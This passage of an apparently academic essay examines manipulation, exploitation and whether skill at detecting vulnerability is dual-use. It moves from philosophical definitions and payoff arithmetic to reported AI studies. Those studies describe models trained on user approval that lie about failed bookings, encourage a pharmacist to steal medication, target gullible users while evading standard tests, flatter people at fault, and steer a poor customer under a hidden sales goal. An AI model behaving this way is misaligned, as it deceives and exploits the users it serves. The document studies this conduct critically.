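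Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they cite journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A girl who sees an advertisement for diet pills at such a moment knows that it is an advertisement, but probably not that she was shown it partly because of her mood.

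Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that people often manipulate each other openly. In one of his cases, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, openly hoping that she will relapse. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, a customer who sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride has not been manipulated. Whether manipulation occurred then depends on the victim's alertness, which makes it too easy to blame victims for not noticing.

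Klenk himself defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and does not care whether his method shows her any reasons for it (p. 13). He may believe she has excellent reasons, but he would have used the same method even if it had revealed none of them to her.

Noggle claims in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulation accounts for a large share of the wrongs people do to one another, especially to friends and loved ones. He holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make the target's fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. This early version has trouble explaining the case of a parent who buys a phone after weeks of nagging, since she may have no false belief or misplaced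 feeling. In 2025 Noggle broadened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment, as when an alcoholic takes a drink she knows she should refuse. It is less certain that people who yield to pressure always act against their better judgment, since the parent may reasonably decide that peace at home is worth the price of a phone.

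### Four cases

Suppose a lender buys lists of people who are behind on their rent and sends them loan offers with the ruinous interest rate printed in large type. A junior manager praises his director's dreadful novel because he wants a promotion. A therapist sees that a client has recovered but lets her keep believing she would fall apart without their weekly session. A doctor's patient refuses his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, so she reminds him that his father died of a stroke and describes what a stroke does.

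| | Gains unfairly from a weakness | Hides the influence | Induces a mistake | Disregards whether the method shows reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Yes | Not the terms, but perhaps the list | Not always | Probably |
| Flatterer | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Therapist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | No | No | Only if she exaggerates | Depends on why she chose it |

The lender can exploit people without manipulating them. A woman who borrows from him to avoid eviction may understand the terms perfectly and make the best choice open to her. He wrongs her by charging so much because she has nowhere else to go. On Klenk's definition, he may also manipulate her if he worded his letter only to get as many replies as possible and printed the rate in large type only because the law requires it.

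The flatterer does roughly the opposite. He deceives the director about her novel, but she may lose nothing by promoting him, and the person he treats unfairly is a better-qualified colleague. Wood might still say that he exploits the director, since he uses her vanity. If she sees what he is doing and promotes him anyway because she enjoys the praise, he has not manipulated her on the hidden-influence view. Klenk would say that he still acted manipulatively. Levinas would agree, because the flatterer approached her obliquely, whether or not the flattery worked.

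The therapist's conduct is wrong under all the definitions, even though his client feels no pressure and is probably grateful to him. Of the four cases, hers is closest to that of the person in "Freedom and Command" who no longer experiences an order as coming from outside. Wertheimer discusses sexual exploitation in psychotherapy, where a client may agree to everything. Such agreement is problematic because therapy often requires a client to rely on the therapist and tell him things she tells no one else. The reliance that helped the first client recover also lets her therapist keep her paying. Butler similarly observed that an infant's need for attachment serves both good parents and violent ones.

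### Using a weakness for someone's own good

The doctor does not exploit her patient, because she takes no unfair benefit from his fear. On Noggle's account, she manipulates him if she tells him the risk is three times what it is in order to frighten him, but not if his fear fits the danger he is really in. Her appeal to emotion is not enough to condemn her. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, for example, are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Klenk would ask whether she described a stroke so that her patient would understand what the tablets are for, or simply because fear would get him to take them.

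Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a similar patient in their 1986 book on informed consent. His doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses a drug he needs. He remains unconvinced but takes it because refusing is awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with her. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation, although the drug is good for him. The comparison suggests that it matters less whether the doctor uses a weakness than whether that weakness can help the patient see why he needs the drug. Fear of a stroke can help him see this, whereas his wish to please his doctor is unrelated to his medical need.

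On most of these definitions, influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and suspects that this is often permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would still have been better to find another way. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that although the man wants her to reach her own goal, he imposes it on her when she is free to give it up.

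Shlomo Cohen disagrees, and sees nothing to regret in most manipulation, because he also counts the small maneuvers people use to put a shy guest at ease. The dispute is partly about how broadly to use the word "manipulation". But a patient who learns that her doctor has been manipulating her feelings may object even if she is glad of the result, and Cohen's harmless examples do not refute her objection.

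A doctor cannot avoid influencing her patients, but that does not justify every way of influencing them. She has to tell them either that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die, and more of them may agree to it if she puts it the first way. Similarly, a man on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

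### Manipulation without a human intention

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked when it makes sense to say that software manipulates people if its designers never meant it to. They proposed four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. A program that recommends videos, and is rewarded for how long people watch over several months, would do better if it changed its users in ways that made them easier to retain. It may never learn to do this, so an incentive does not establish manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will serve its objective. They use the term to separate a regular pattern from an accident, not to suggest that the system has a mind, but they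 found no agreed way to measure intent.

Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change her. They thought manipulation probably required it, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. The recovering alcoholic is a counterexample, because she knows what her rival is doing and does not accept it, but he does not force her to drink.

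Harm is hard to identify for a different reason. It requires comparing a person with how she would have been without the system, and it is not clear whether she would have used a competing service or none at all. Not all influence can be treated as harmful either, since a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

The flatterer and the therapist both have counterparts among such systems. A chatbot rewarded in training for winning people's approval has an incentive to praise bad novels. A companion app rewarded in training for return visits has an incentive to make its users dependent, whatever its designers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists psychological dependence among the unintended effects of products optimized for engagement.

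Later work has therefore loosened the requirement of intent. *Rethinking Manipulation* looks at the function a design serves, even if no individual or company intended the result. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies his test to generative AI, asking whether its influence aims to be effective without also aiming to reveal reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing an intention to a system based on the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself. Failing that, one could ask whether its makers could have foreseen the harm, as courts do in negligence cases.

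The requirement that manipulation be covert has also changed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from her. This covers a shopping assistant whose advice is visible but whose instructions to favor one brand are hidden. It would not cover a gambling app that openly states its aim of keeping people playing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) can cover the app because it defines manipulation as circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting her biases. But its definition also requires the circumvention to be deliberate, which brings back the problem of intent. The paper separates attempts to manipulate from their results, so a failed attempt still counts.

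*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) classifies an influence as manipulative or not before judging whether it is wrong, so influence that benefits the user can still be manipulative. This agrees with what most of the philosophers say about the doctor who makes her patient afraid of upsetting her.

The lender could also use such a system to find borrowers. If he told an advertising program only to find people who will accept his loans, it might learn to target people who are behind on their rent, even though nobody asked it to look for desperate people. Whether the program manipulated anyone is debatable. It is clearer that the lender exploited the borrowers, because he still collects the interest.

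## Whether skill at detecting vulnerability is inherently dual-use

A lender's program for finding people who are behind on their rent could also help a charity prevent evictions. The charity could run it on the same records and send an adviser to each person the lender would send an offer. The program is dual-use in the ordinary sense that it can serve both good and harmful ends. Calling the skill *inherently* dual-use could mean that somebody can misuse it, that no version of it helps carers without helping exploiters equally, or that having it pushes the holder toward misuse. These claims need different evidence. If a swindler got hold of a crisis line's software, that would support the first claim, but it wouldn't show that the crisis line's own staff will start swindling people.

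### Dual-use in research ethics

Governments first worried about dual-use technologies and materials, which they tried to restrict through measures such as export controls. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an American report of 2004 moved the concern to research itself and introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial life sciences research whose results somebody could misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, complain that the label has failed to mark out the research that needs extra scrutiny. This is unsurprising, since almost any finding could help someone do harm. A US advisory board's narrower definition, quoted in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, counts research as "of concern" only if one can reasonably anticipate that its results "could be directly misapplied"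 to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) says the dual-use problem arises when someone is deciding whether to produce or spread scientific knowledge that people could use well or badly, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb faced this problem. Douglas also mentions research on oxytocin, a hormone that affects trust, which someone might use to manipulate people covertly.

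Someone facing a dual-use problem can try to resolve it by assessing the likely uses and then deciding, or try to escape it, for example by finding a way to prevent misuse without giving up the benefits. Some scientists have done neither, arguing that applications are other people's business. Douglas replies that we expect makers of household cleaners to consider whether customers are using their products to make drugs, and he sees no obvious reason to expect less of scientists.

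*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended harm, such as a companion app making its users dependent. Of the 48 professionals who completed the paper's survey, 77 percent thought dual use at least somewhat important to their own research. Yet when asked how they prevented misuse, nearly a third said they took no steps, which was the most common answer.

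### Somebody can misuse it

The argument that somebody can misuse the skill is short:

1. A person's vulnerability gives others a way to harm her as well as a way to help her.
2. Someone who correctly detects the vulnerability learns what that way is.
3. What he learns does not determine which of the two he will do.
4. Therefore someone can misuse the skill.

The weakest premise in the argument for dual use is that someone who recognizes vulnerability can still choose whether to protect or exploit it. Wang Yangming would have denied this, since he held that people who fail to act well do not yet really know. But prisoners who were good at telling from people's walks who had been victimized are evidence for the premise, as are competent swindlers.

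The argument therefore succeeds, but it shows only that a detector of vulnerability can be misused, as can a bread knife or a nursing degree. To show that the detector poses a dual-use problem in Douglas's sense, one has to estimate how serious the risk is, which depends on who has the detector and what they stand to gain or lose by using it.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 2 percent, or 200 people, are vulnerable. A detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, producing 180 true flags and 490 false ones. A carer approaches everyone it flags. Each true flag gains her 10 because she can help, and each false flag loses her 1 in wasted time, so her total is 180 × 10 − 490 × 1 = 1,310. An exploiter who approaches the same people to take their money, with the same payoffs, also gains 1,310.

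Each of them should approach a user only when the expected gain is positive. If *p* is the probability that the user is vulnerable, *B* the benefit of a true flag and *C* the cost of a false one, this means that

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, and so *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If approaching a vulnerable user gains 10 and approaching anyone else loses 1, an approach is worthwhile only when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. Only 2 percent of users are vulnerable, so approaching all 10,000 would lose 7,800 overall. Of the 670 users the detector flags, 180 are vulnerable, or about 27 percent. The detector helps both the carer and the exploiter by picking out a group for whom the probability is above the threshold.

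The result changes a good deal with the cost of approaching someone who isn't vulnerable:

| Cost of a wrong approach | Probability needed | Gain from approaching everyone | Gain from approaching flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,020 | 1,751 |
| 1 | 9% | −7,800 | 1,310 |
| 5 | 33% | −47,000 | −650 |

A safeguard that raises the exploiter's cost per false flag to 5 turns his profit into a loss of 650. The cost might rise because the people he wrongly approaches report him, or because his bank closes his account after a few complaints. The carer's cost stays at 1, so she still gains 1,310. Letting victims recover their money would have a similar effect, since even with his cost at 1, the exploiter loses money once a true flag brings him less than about 2.7. Making the detector worse hurts the carer too. If it found only half of the vulnerable users and still raised 490 false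 flags, the carer and the exploiter would each gain only 510.

Keeping the detector from the exploiter achieves much less when approaching people is very cheap. If each approach costs 0.1, he already makes 1,020 by approaching everyone, and the detector adds only 731. If the cost fell below about 0.02, he would do better to ignore the detector, because he would lose more from the twenty victims it misses than he would save by making fewer approaches. Stopping this kind of exploitation requires making approaches more expensive or less profitable.

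Raising the cost may not stop the exploiter completely, because he may be able to make the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting finds 120 of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 98 others. At a cost of 5 per wrong flag, he would earn 1,200 − 490 = 710. The safeguard would protect 60 people, but the 120 still at risk would be those whose vulnerability is easiest to see.

### Herley on how scammers find their victims

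*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derives the same rule for online fraud. Herley calls a target viable if attacking it would be profitable. If one person in a hundred is viable, attacking everyone pays only when a success brings in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

He used the rule to explain why so many fraudulent emails mention Nigeria, which many people associate with email fraud. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, so a scammer loses most on people who answer and later become suspicious. A story that most readers find ridiculous puts these people off at once, and the few who still reply are more likely to pay. On this account, the scammer needs very little skill at detecting vulnerability because his victims identify themselves.

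Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, and that beginners may be copying an old format because it is easy. The objection is fair as applied to his explanation of the emails, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Fraud becomes much harder as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure. When the share of people who can be defrauded profitably falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number the scammer defrauds falls almost 24-fold, because there are fewer of them to find and he has to be pickier about whom he targets. He also has trouble learning whom to pick, since that takes many examples of victims.

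Herley constructs a case in which everyone is vulnerable but few people are harmed. There are 10,000 kinds of fraud, each of which works on one person in 10,000, and the most profitable strategy would defraud fewer than 1 percent of the population. So everyone can be vulnerable, as Butler claims, while most people are fairly safe from swindlers, provided that people are vulnerable in different ways and it is expensive to find out how.

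A conversational AI system could remove much of this protection because it can carry on a long correspondence cheaply and adapt to the person it is talking to. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that ordinary advertising has to appeal broadly, whereas a model that has learned someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to that person. A swindler with such a model would no longer need a separate method for each kind of weakness.

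Herley suggests adding decoys, plausible targets that yield nothing, so that false positives protect the real users. In the example with 10,000 users, 1,310 decoys flagged by the detector would eliminate the exploiter's profit by adding a cost of 1 each. They would also waste the carer's time unless the service's operators told her which users were decoys.

### Whether it helps exploiters as much as carers

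Someone who thinks that every version of the detector helps both sides equally could argue as follows:

1. Carers and exploiters need the same information, namely who is vulnerable and how.
2. Any detector that gives carers this information can give it to exploiters.
3. The information is worth as much to exploiters as to carers.
4. Therefore every version of the detector helps exploiters as much as carers.

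The weakest premise is that the information is worth the same to the carer and the exploiter. Each gained 1,310 only because the example gave them the same payoffs. In practice, a missed case matters more to the carer, who has failed at her job if she misses a suicidal user, than to the exploiter, who moves on to another target.

If each missed crisis counts as a loss of 90 for the carer, she should approach a user when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C* + 90), which is about 1 percent instead of 9. She will prefer a looser detector that finds nearly everyone in crisis, even if it produces many more false flags. The table compares three settings.

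| Setting | Vulnerable users flagged | Others flagged | Carer's total | Exploiter's total, wrong approach costs 1 | Exploiter's total, wrong approach costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 120 | 98 | −6,098 | 1,102 | 710 |
| Middle | 180 | 490 | −490 | 1,310 | −650 |
| Loose | 196 | 1,470 | 130 | 490 | −5,390 |

The loose setting works best for the carer and worst for the exploiter. A version that gives out only loose flags and hides the underlying scores would help her more than him. If he could see the scores, he could approach the users with the highest ones. The loose setting also flags 1,470 people who are in no danger. That is tolerable if a flag adds a helpline number to a reply, but not if it sends the police to someone's door.

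People who help the vulnerable and people who exploit them need only some of the same information. Herley notes that rich people are not necessarily viable targets, because a scammer must also be able to get the money out. Vulnerable people are not necessarily viable targets either. A homeless man in despair needs a carer's attention but has little a swindler could take, while a mildly lonely widow with savings would interest a swindler far more than she would interest a crisis line. A detector trained to find people in crisis would therefore be less useful to a swindler than one trained to find people who will pay.

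Whether exploiters can get everything carers get from a detector depends on what it records. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should detect vulnerable situations rather than vulnerable people. A situation includes the user's condition, the topic of conversation, how the relationship is developing, and product features such as memory and constant availability. Someone can become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or a diagnosis. A system should therefore infer only what it needs for its reply and let that assessment expire. For example, it can recognize that agreeing with a user's fear of persecution would be unsafe without deciding whether he has psychosis.

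An assessment that expires is much less useful to the lender, who wants a list of names he can buy and keep. But the proposal has difficulty with slow harms. Xu and colleagues also want systems to notice when a user is becoming too attached, which they say shows only across many conversations. A system would therefore have to remember something about the user, and a thief or a new owner of the company could use that memory too. Xu and colleagues also concede that current systems do not reliably meet their requirements.

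They make an exception for children, whom they would protect more strongly from the start. A child may learn what to expect from a relationship through thousands of ordinary conversations, none of which contains a sign of trouble. In such cases, a service can protect its users better by knowing their age than by detecting distress well.

Gârbacea considers the objection that personalized models are "inherently more dangerous" because they learn how to exploit each user. She replies that making everyone use a model trained on average preferences also manipulates them, through homogenization. This is unconvincing because a model can suit someone badly without exploiting a weakness. Her more practical answer is to limit what a model may adapt. It could freely adjust its style and tone, would need safeguards with vulnerable people, and would give everyone the same facts and safety information.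 These limits would stop a model from telling a gambler that his luck is about to change. But a model could still use its tone to flatter, exploiting someone's wish for approval without changing any facts.

### Asking and telling

A carer can usually tell people what she has noticed and ask what would help. The charity's adviser can tell a tenant that he seems to be behind on his rent, and he can correct her if the records are wrong. Xu and colleagues would likewise let users contest a system's assessment and have the system treat their accounts of their own situations as evidence. When a carer asks, her detection only has to be accurate enough to justify the question. Most swindlers can't be this open, because a widow who learns that a man chose her for her loneliness and her savings is unlikely to go on trusting him.

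Openness is still an imperfect test, because exploitation can be open and some care has to be discreet. The lender prints his interest rate in large type, and the man who drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic hides nothing. A doctor who suspects that a patient's husband beats her, however, should not bring it up while he is in the room.

Openness is also harder to judge in an AI system than in a person. A customer may sense that a salesman has an ulterior motive, but she has little chance of sensing an objective built into an AI's training data and reward functions. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes "weaponized empathy", responses that sound caring but serve to steer people's behavior and extract information from them. In its study, 65 percent of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35 percent believed it can have them.

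*AI and My Values* proposes separating supportive content from suggestions, and showing users the system's reasoning so that they can work out its intention. Separating the two would make it easier for people to notice when comfort turns into a sales pitch. Showing the reasoning is less reliable, because a system trained to keep people subscribed might give a kind explanation of its reply without mentioning subscriptions. Requiring the company to disclose what it rewarded in training would be more informative.

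### Whether having the skill pushes people toward misuse

The claim that the skill itself pushes its holder toward misuse is closest to what Levinas said about temptation. The argument for it has two premises:

1. Whoever detects a vulnerability sees an opportunity to gain at someone's expense.
2. Seeing such an opportunity pushes a person to take it.
3. Therefore having the skill pushes its holder toward misuse.

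The second premise is weaker because an opportunity attracts only someone who wants what it offers. Nearly all of Milgram's volunteers held back when they could choose the shock level themselves. Burggraeve's view that the self looks at others for its own advantage could supply the missing motive. But the motive to exploit would then come from self-interest, and skill at detecting vulnerability would only reveal opportunities to act on it.

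A weaker version of the claim is true. When a wrong approach costs 1, the exploiter in the example makes money only if he has the detector. The detector makes exploitation profitable without making him greedier, and someone who cares only about profit will then take it up. This resembles Collins's account of violence, in which a victim's weakness removes an obstacle for people who already want to fight.

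A company can also face this kind of pressure when nobody in it wishes users harm. Suppose a companion app detects loneliness to suggest ways of meeting people, but the company earns more the longer users stay. Every manager with a revenue target then has a reason to use the same signal to keep lonely users talking. If training rewards the app for return visits, the app itself may learn to do the same, as some models in experiments have learned to target susceptible users. The company could keep the detector and remove most of the pressure by changing how it makes money and what it rewards.

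*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, by Crable, describes research by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California. Lulla prompts chatbots to adopt personalities high in psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism, and they do so easily, often becoming darker than the prompt asked for. When Lulla prompts them to be very kind, they become only neutral. These results are worrying, but they don't necessarily show a more general pull toward harm, because the harmful behavior came from the prompts and not from any skill at reading people. The models also already had safety training, so they may have had less room to become kinder than to become crueler.

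### Adding concern to inference

If a system's objective determines how it uses what it detects, designers could try to build concern for people into that objective. Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argued that work on artificial empathy had focused on inferring feelings and performing suitable responses, and that leaving out affect promotes sociopathic behavior. They wanted to give AI an artificial vulnerability of its own. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the group, told Crable that an empathic AI must act as if harm and benefit to others "are occurring to itself".

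The comparison with sociopaths is of limited use for predicting harm. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that a psychopath's emotional machinery is blunted, whereas a language model has none. A psychopath is dangerous partly because he wants money, sex or status and doesn't mind whom he hurts to get them. A system without feelings may have no such wants, and whether it does harm depends on what its training and instructions lead it to pursue.

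*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standardized psychological tests. Large models scored higher than people, including psychology students, on understanding thoughts and emotions, but lower on sharing emotions. The paper treats the lack of feeling as an advantage, concluding that such models could offer consistent support without emotional fatigue. That is plausible for a caller who needs patience at four in the morning, but a patient system can also keep pressuring a reluctant customer for hours. Scores on tests made for people are also doubtful evidence about whether a model shares anyone's feelings.

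Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the idea in a simulation. Man had also worked on the 2023 proposal. Two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. One of them, the possessor, controls the food, and at every step it can eat or pass the food to its partner. It learns to reduce a quantity called its drive, which is greater when its energy is low. In one version the possessor receives information about its partner's energy, but its drive depends only on its own. In another it doesn't receive that information, but its partner's need becomes part of its drive:

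*D* = *D*(possessor) + *w* × *D*(partner), with *w* = 0.5.

The possessor learned to share only when the two drives were coupled, even if it had information about the partner's need. With both coupling and information, it learned to pass food mainly when the partner's energy was low. Yoshida and Man then tried a harder version, in which the possessor had to carry the food to its partner and infer the partner's state from an outward expression. The pair lasted about 350 steps with inference alone, about 2,100 with coupling alone, and up to about 2,800 with both.

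These results support the claim that inference doesn't produce help unless something in the system gives weight to the other's welfare, though the setup nearly guarantees this. Yoshida and Man show that an uncoupled possessor always does best by eating, so no amount of information about its partner could have given it a reason to share. The uncoupled possessor was indifferent to its partner. A designer could make a possessor hostile just by changing *w* from 0.5 to −0.5, so that its partner's hunger raised its reward. The possessor could use the same skill at reading expressions with either value.

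The simulation gives even less support to the idea that a machine must be vulnerable itself. The partner's need was the term that produced the sharing, and designers could reward a system for meeting other people's needs without giving it needs of its own. *Tool or Companion?* likewise treats human concern as something that can follow from understanding another person's emotions as well as from sharing them.

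Giving a machine needs of its own could also make it more dangerous. When *w* is 0.5, an agent's own drive counts twice as much as its partner's. This weighting builds in the striving to persist that Levinas thought the face has to interrupt. A machine that can be harmed may, like Jacob, have a reason to strike first that a machine with nothing to lose would lack.

Coupling a system to people's distress creates another problem if the system detects distress only through what they express, because it then benefits whenever they appear to feel better. In the simulation, only food could make this happen, but a chatbot can also do it by soothing someone. Xu and colleagues warn that in an emergency, soothing may delay a user from seeking help. A system with this kind of concern could calm a man who has taken an overdose instead of telling him to call an ambulance.

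Critics from care ethics, which bases morality on how people respond to one another's needs, doubt that simulated feeling can substitute for real care. *Why care resists coding* argues that simulated feeling copies the surface of empathy without its moral basis, and adds that human empathy has its own risks, such as projecting one's feelings onto someone else. This is a reason not to call such a system caring, but it is less clearly a reason not to use one. A person in danger may benefit from a reliable prompt to call for help even if the software does not care about her.

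A more serious objection is that people might harm the machine. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium until 2050 on work toward conscious machines, because they might be able to suffer. An agent with a single number for its energy presumably can't suffer. But the more closely designers imitate human vulnerability to make a machine safe for people, the more reason there is to ask what people might do to it.

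## What AI systems have done with signs of vulnerability

A chatbot trained on user approval can learn to exploit people who approve too easily, even if its developers didn't intend it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this in experiments with simulated users, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and later studies have built on their result.

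### Training on approval

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which makes the ratings attractive to train on. Williams and colleagues studied what a model would learn from such training, using simulated users because testing on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

The main model Williams and colleagues trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it held a batch of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled replies from the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and those from the worst-rated sixteenth as bad. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, to make replies like the good ones more likely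 and replies like the bad ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

The conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling or drugs and hoped for encouragement. In the second, users wanted to book a trip or a table but could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views.

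When every simulated user rewarded bad replies, the model learned harmful behavior in all four settings within a few rounds. It claimed failed bookings had gone through, and it left out the dangers of whatever an undecided user was weighing. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained model calls her plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so nobody notices.

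### Singling out the susceptible

Most people would not welcome that advice from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, whose approval the model could win by harmful means, and others who rewarded good advice. Each user came with notes like those a chatbot with a memory keeps from earlier conversations. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

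Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. Because the notes made gameable users easy to detect, Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, with half the users gameable. Without notes, the model could still learn to tell users apart by how they wrote about their problems. When these clues were faint, it struggled if it could reply only once, but not if it could reply twice. In another version, both groups opened with the same messages, so the model had to tell them apart by how they reacted. It ended up giving harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

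In one version, the only clue in the notes was the user's favorite color. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit people who liked red. A model can therefore target vulnerable people without understanding vulnerability, as long as it can detect a trait that correlates with approving too easily. These follow-ups do not show, however, that a model without notes could find a group as small as 2 percent of users.

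### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere.

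In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge missed much of this, although it could see the failed bookings and had been instructed to count hiding an error as deception.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. After training in which 2 percent of users were gameable, the model scored about the same as before on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A tester who doesn't resemble a gameable user would never see the harmful replies. Adding safe examples improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, so a company could easily think it had solved the problem.

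The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues built the gameable users themselves. Their experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many people do. The booking tool also failed every time, and users who took harmful advice had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings. Real people may later regret taking such advice, though probably too late to affect a rating given on the spot. Larger models, up to Google's Gemma-2-27B, also became harmful, but even these are small by current commercial standards.

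### When a model cannot tell who wants flattery

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that targeting depends on what information a model has about its users. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be empathetic by rewarding it according to how simulated users felt at the end of a conversation. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault.

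The model had no reliable way to tell who wanted flattery, and it became more likely to side with everyone, not just those people. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of flattery-seekers in training, it cleared people who were at fault about three to four percentage points more often.

Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to find out whether the model had lost its ability to judge fault. Let *H* be the rate at which it sides with people who are not at fault and *F* the rate at which it sides with people who are. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then

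*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The quantity *d′* measures how well the model's verdicts separate the two groups, and *c* measures how reluctant it is to take anyone's side. Before training, *H* was 61 percent and *F* was 34 percent, so *d′* was about 0.69 and *c* about 0.07. Raising the share of flattery-seekers from zero to half lowered *c* by 0.46, while *d′* stayed about the same or rose slightly. With *d′* unchanged, a drop of that size would raise *H* to about 77 percent and *F* to about 52 percent. The model could still distinguish the people who were at fault, but it less often said that they were.

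Asking for honesty hardly helped. When people who were at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, it sided with them 11 percentage points more often than it had before training. Without that request, the increase was 13 points.

When users stated what they wanted during training, the model targeted them much as Williams and colleagues' model had. It sided with at least 96 percent of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on everyone else than before training. The two studies are therefore compatible. Flattery earns reward from some users and loses it with others, so a model will flatter selectively if it can tell them apart, and otherwise settle on whatever earns the most reward on average. Making a model worse at detecting vulnerability would therefore spread a milder form of the harm to people who had been safe, rather than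 remove it.

The effect may extend beyond models trained for experiments. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six publicly released empathetic models that Zhang and colleagues could test also sided more often with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that OpenAI had disclosed sycophancy as a risk of learning from user feedback.

### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

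A business can also instruct an assistant to sell something, and the assistant may use a customer's troubles to do it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who is short of money and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. After a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

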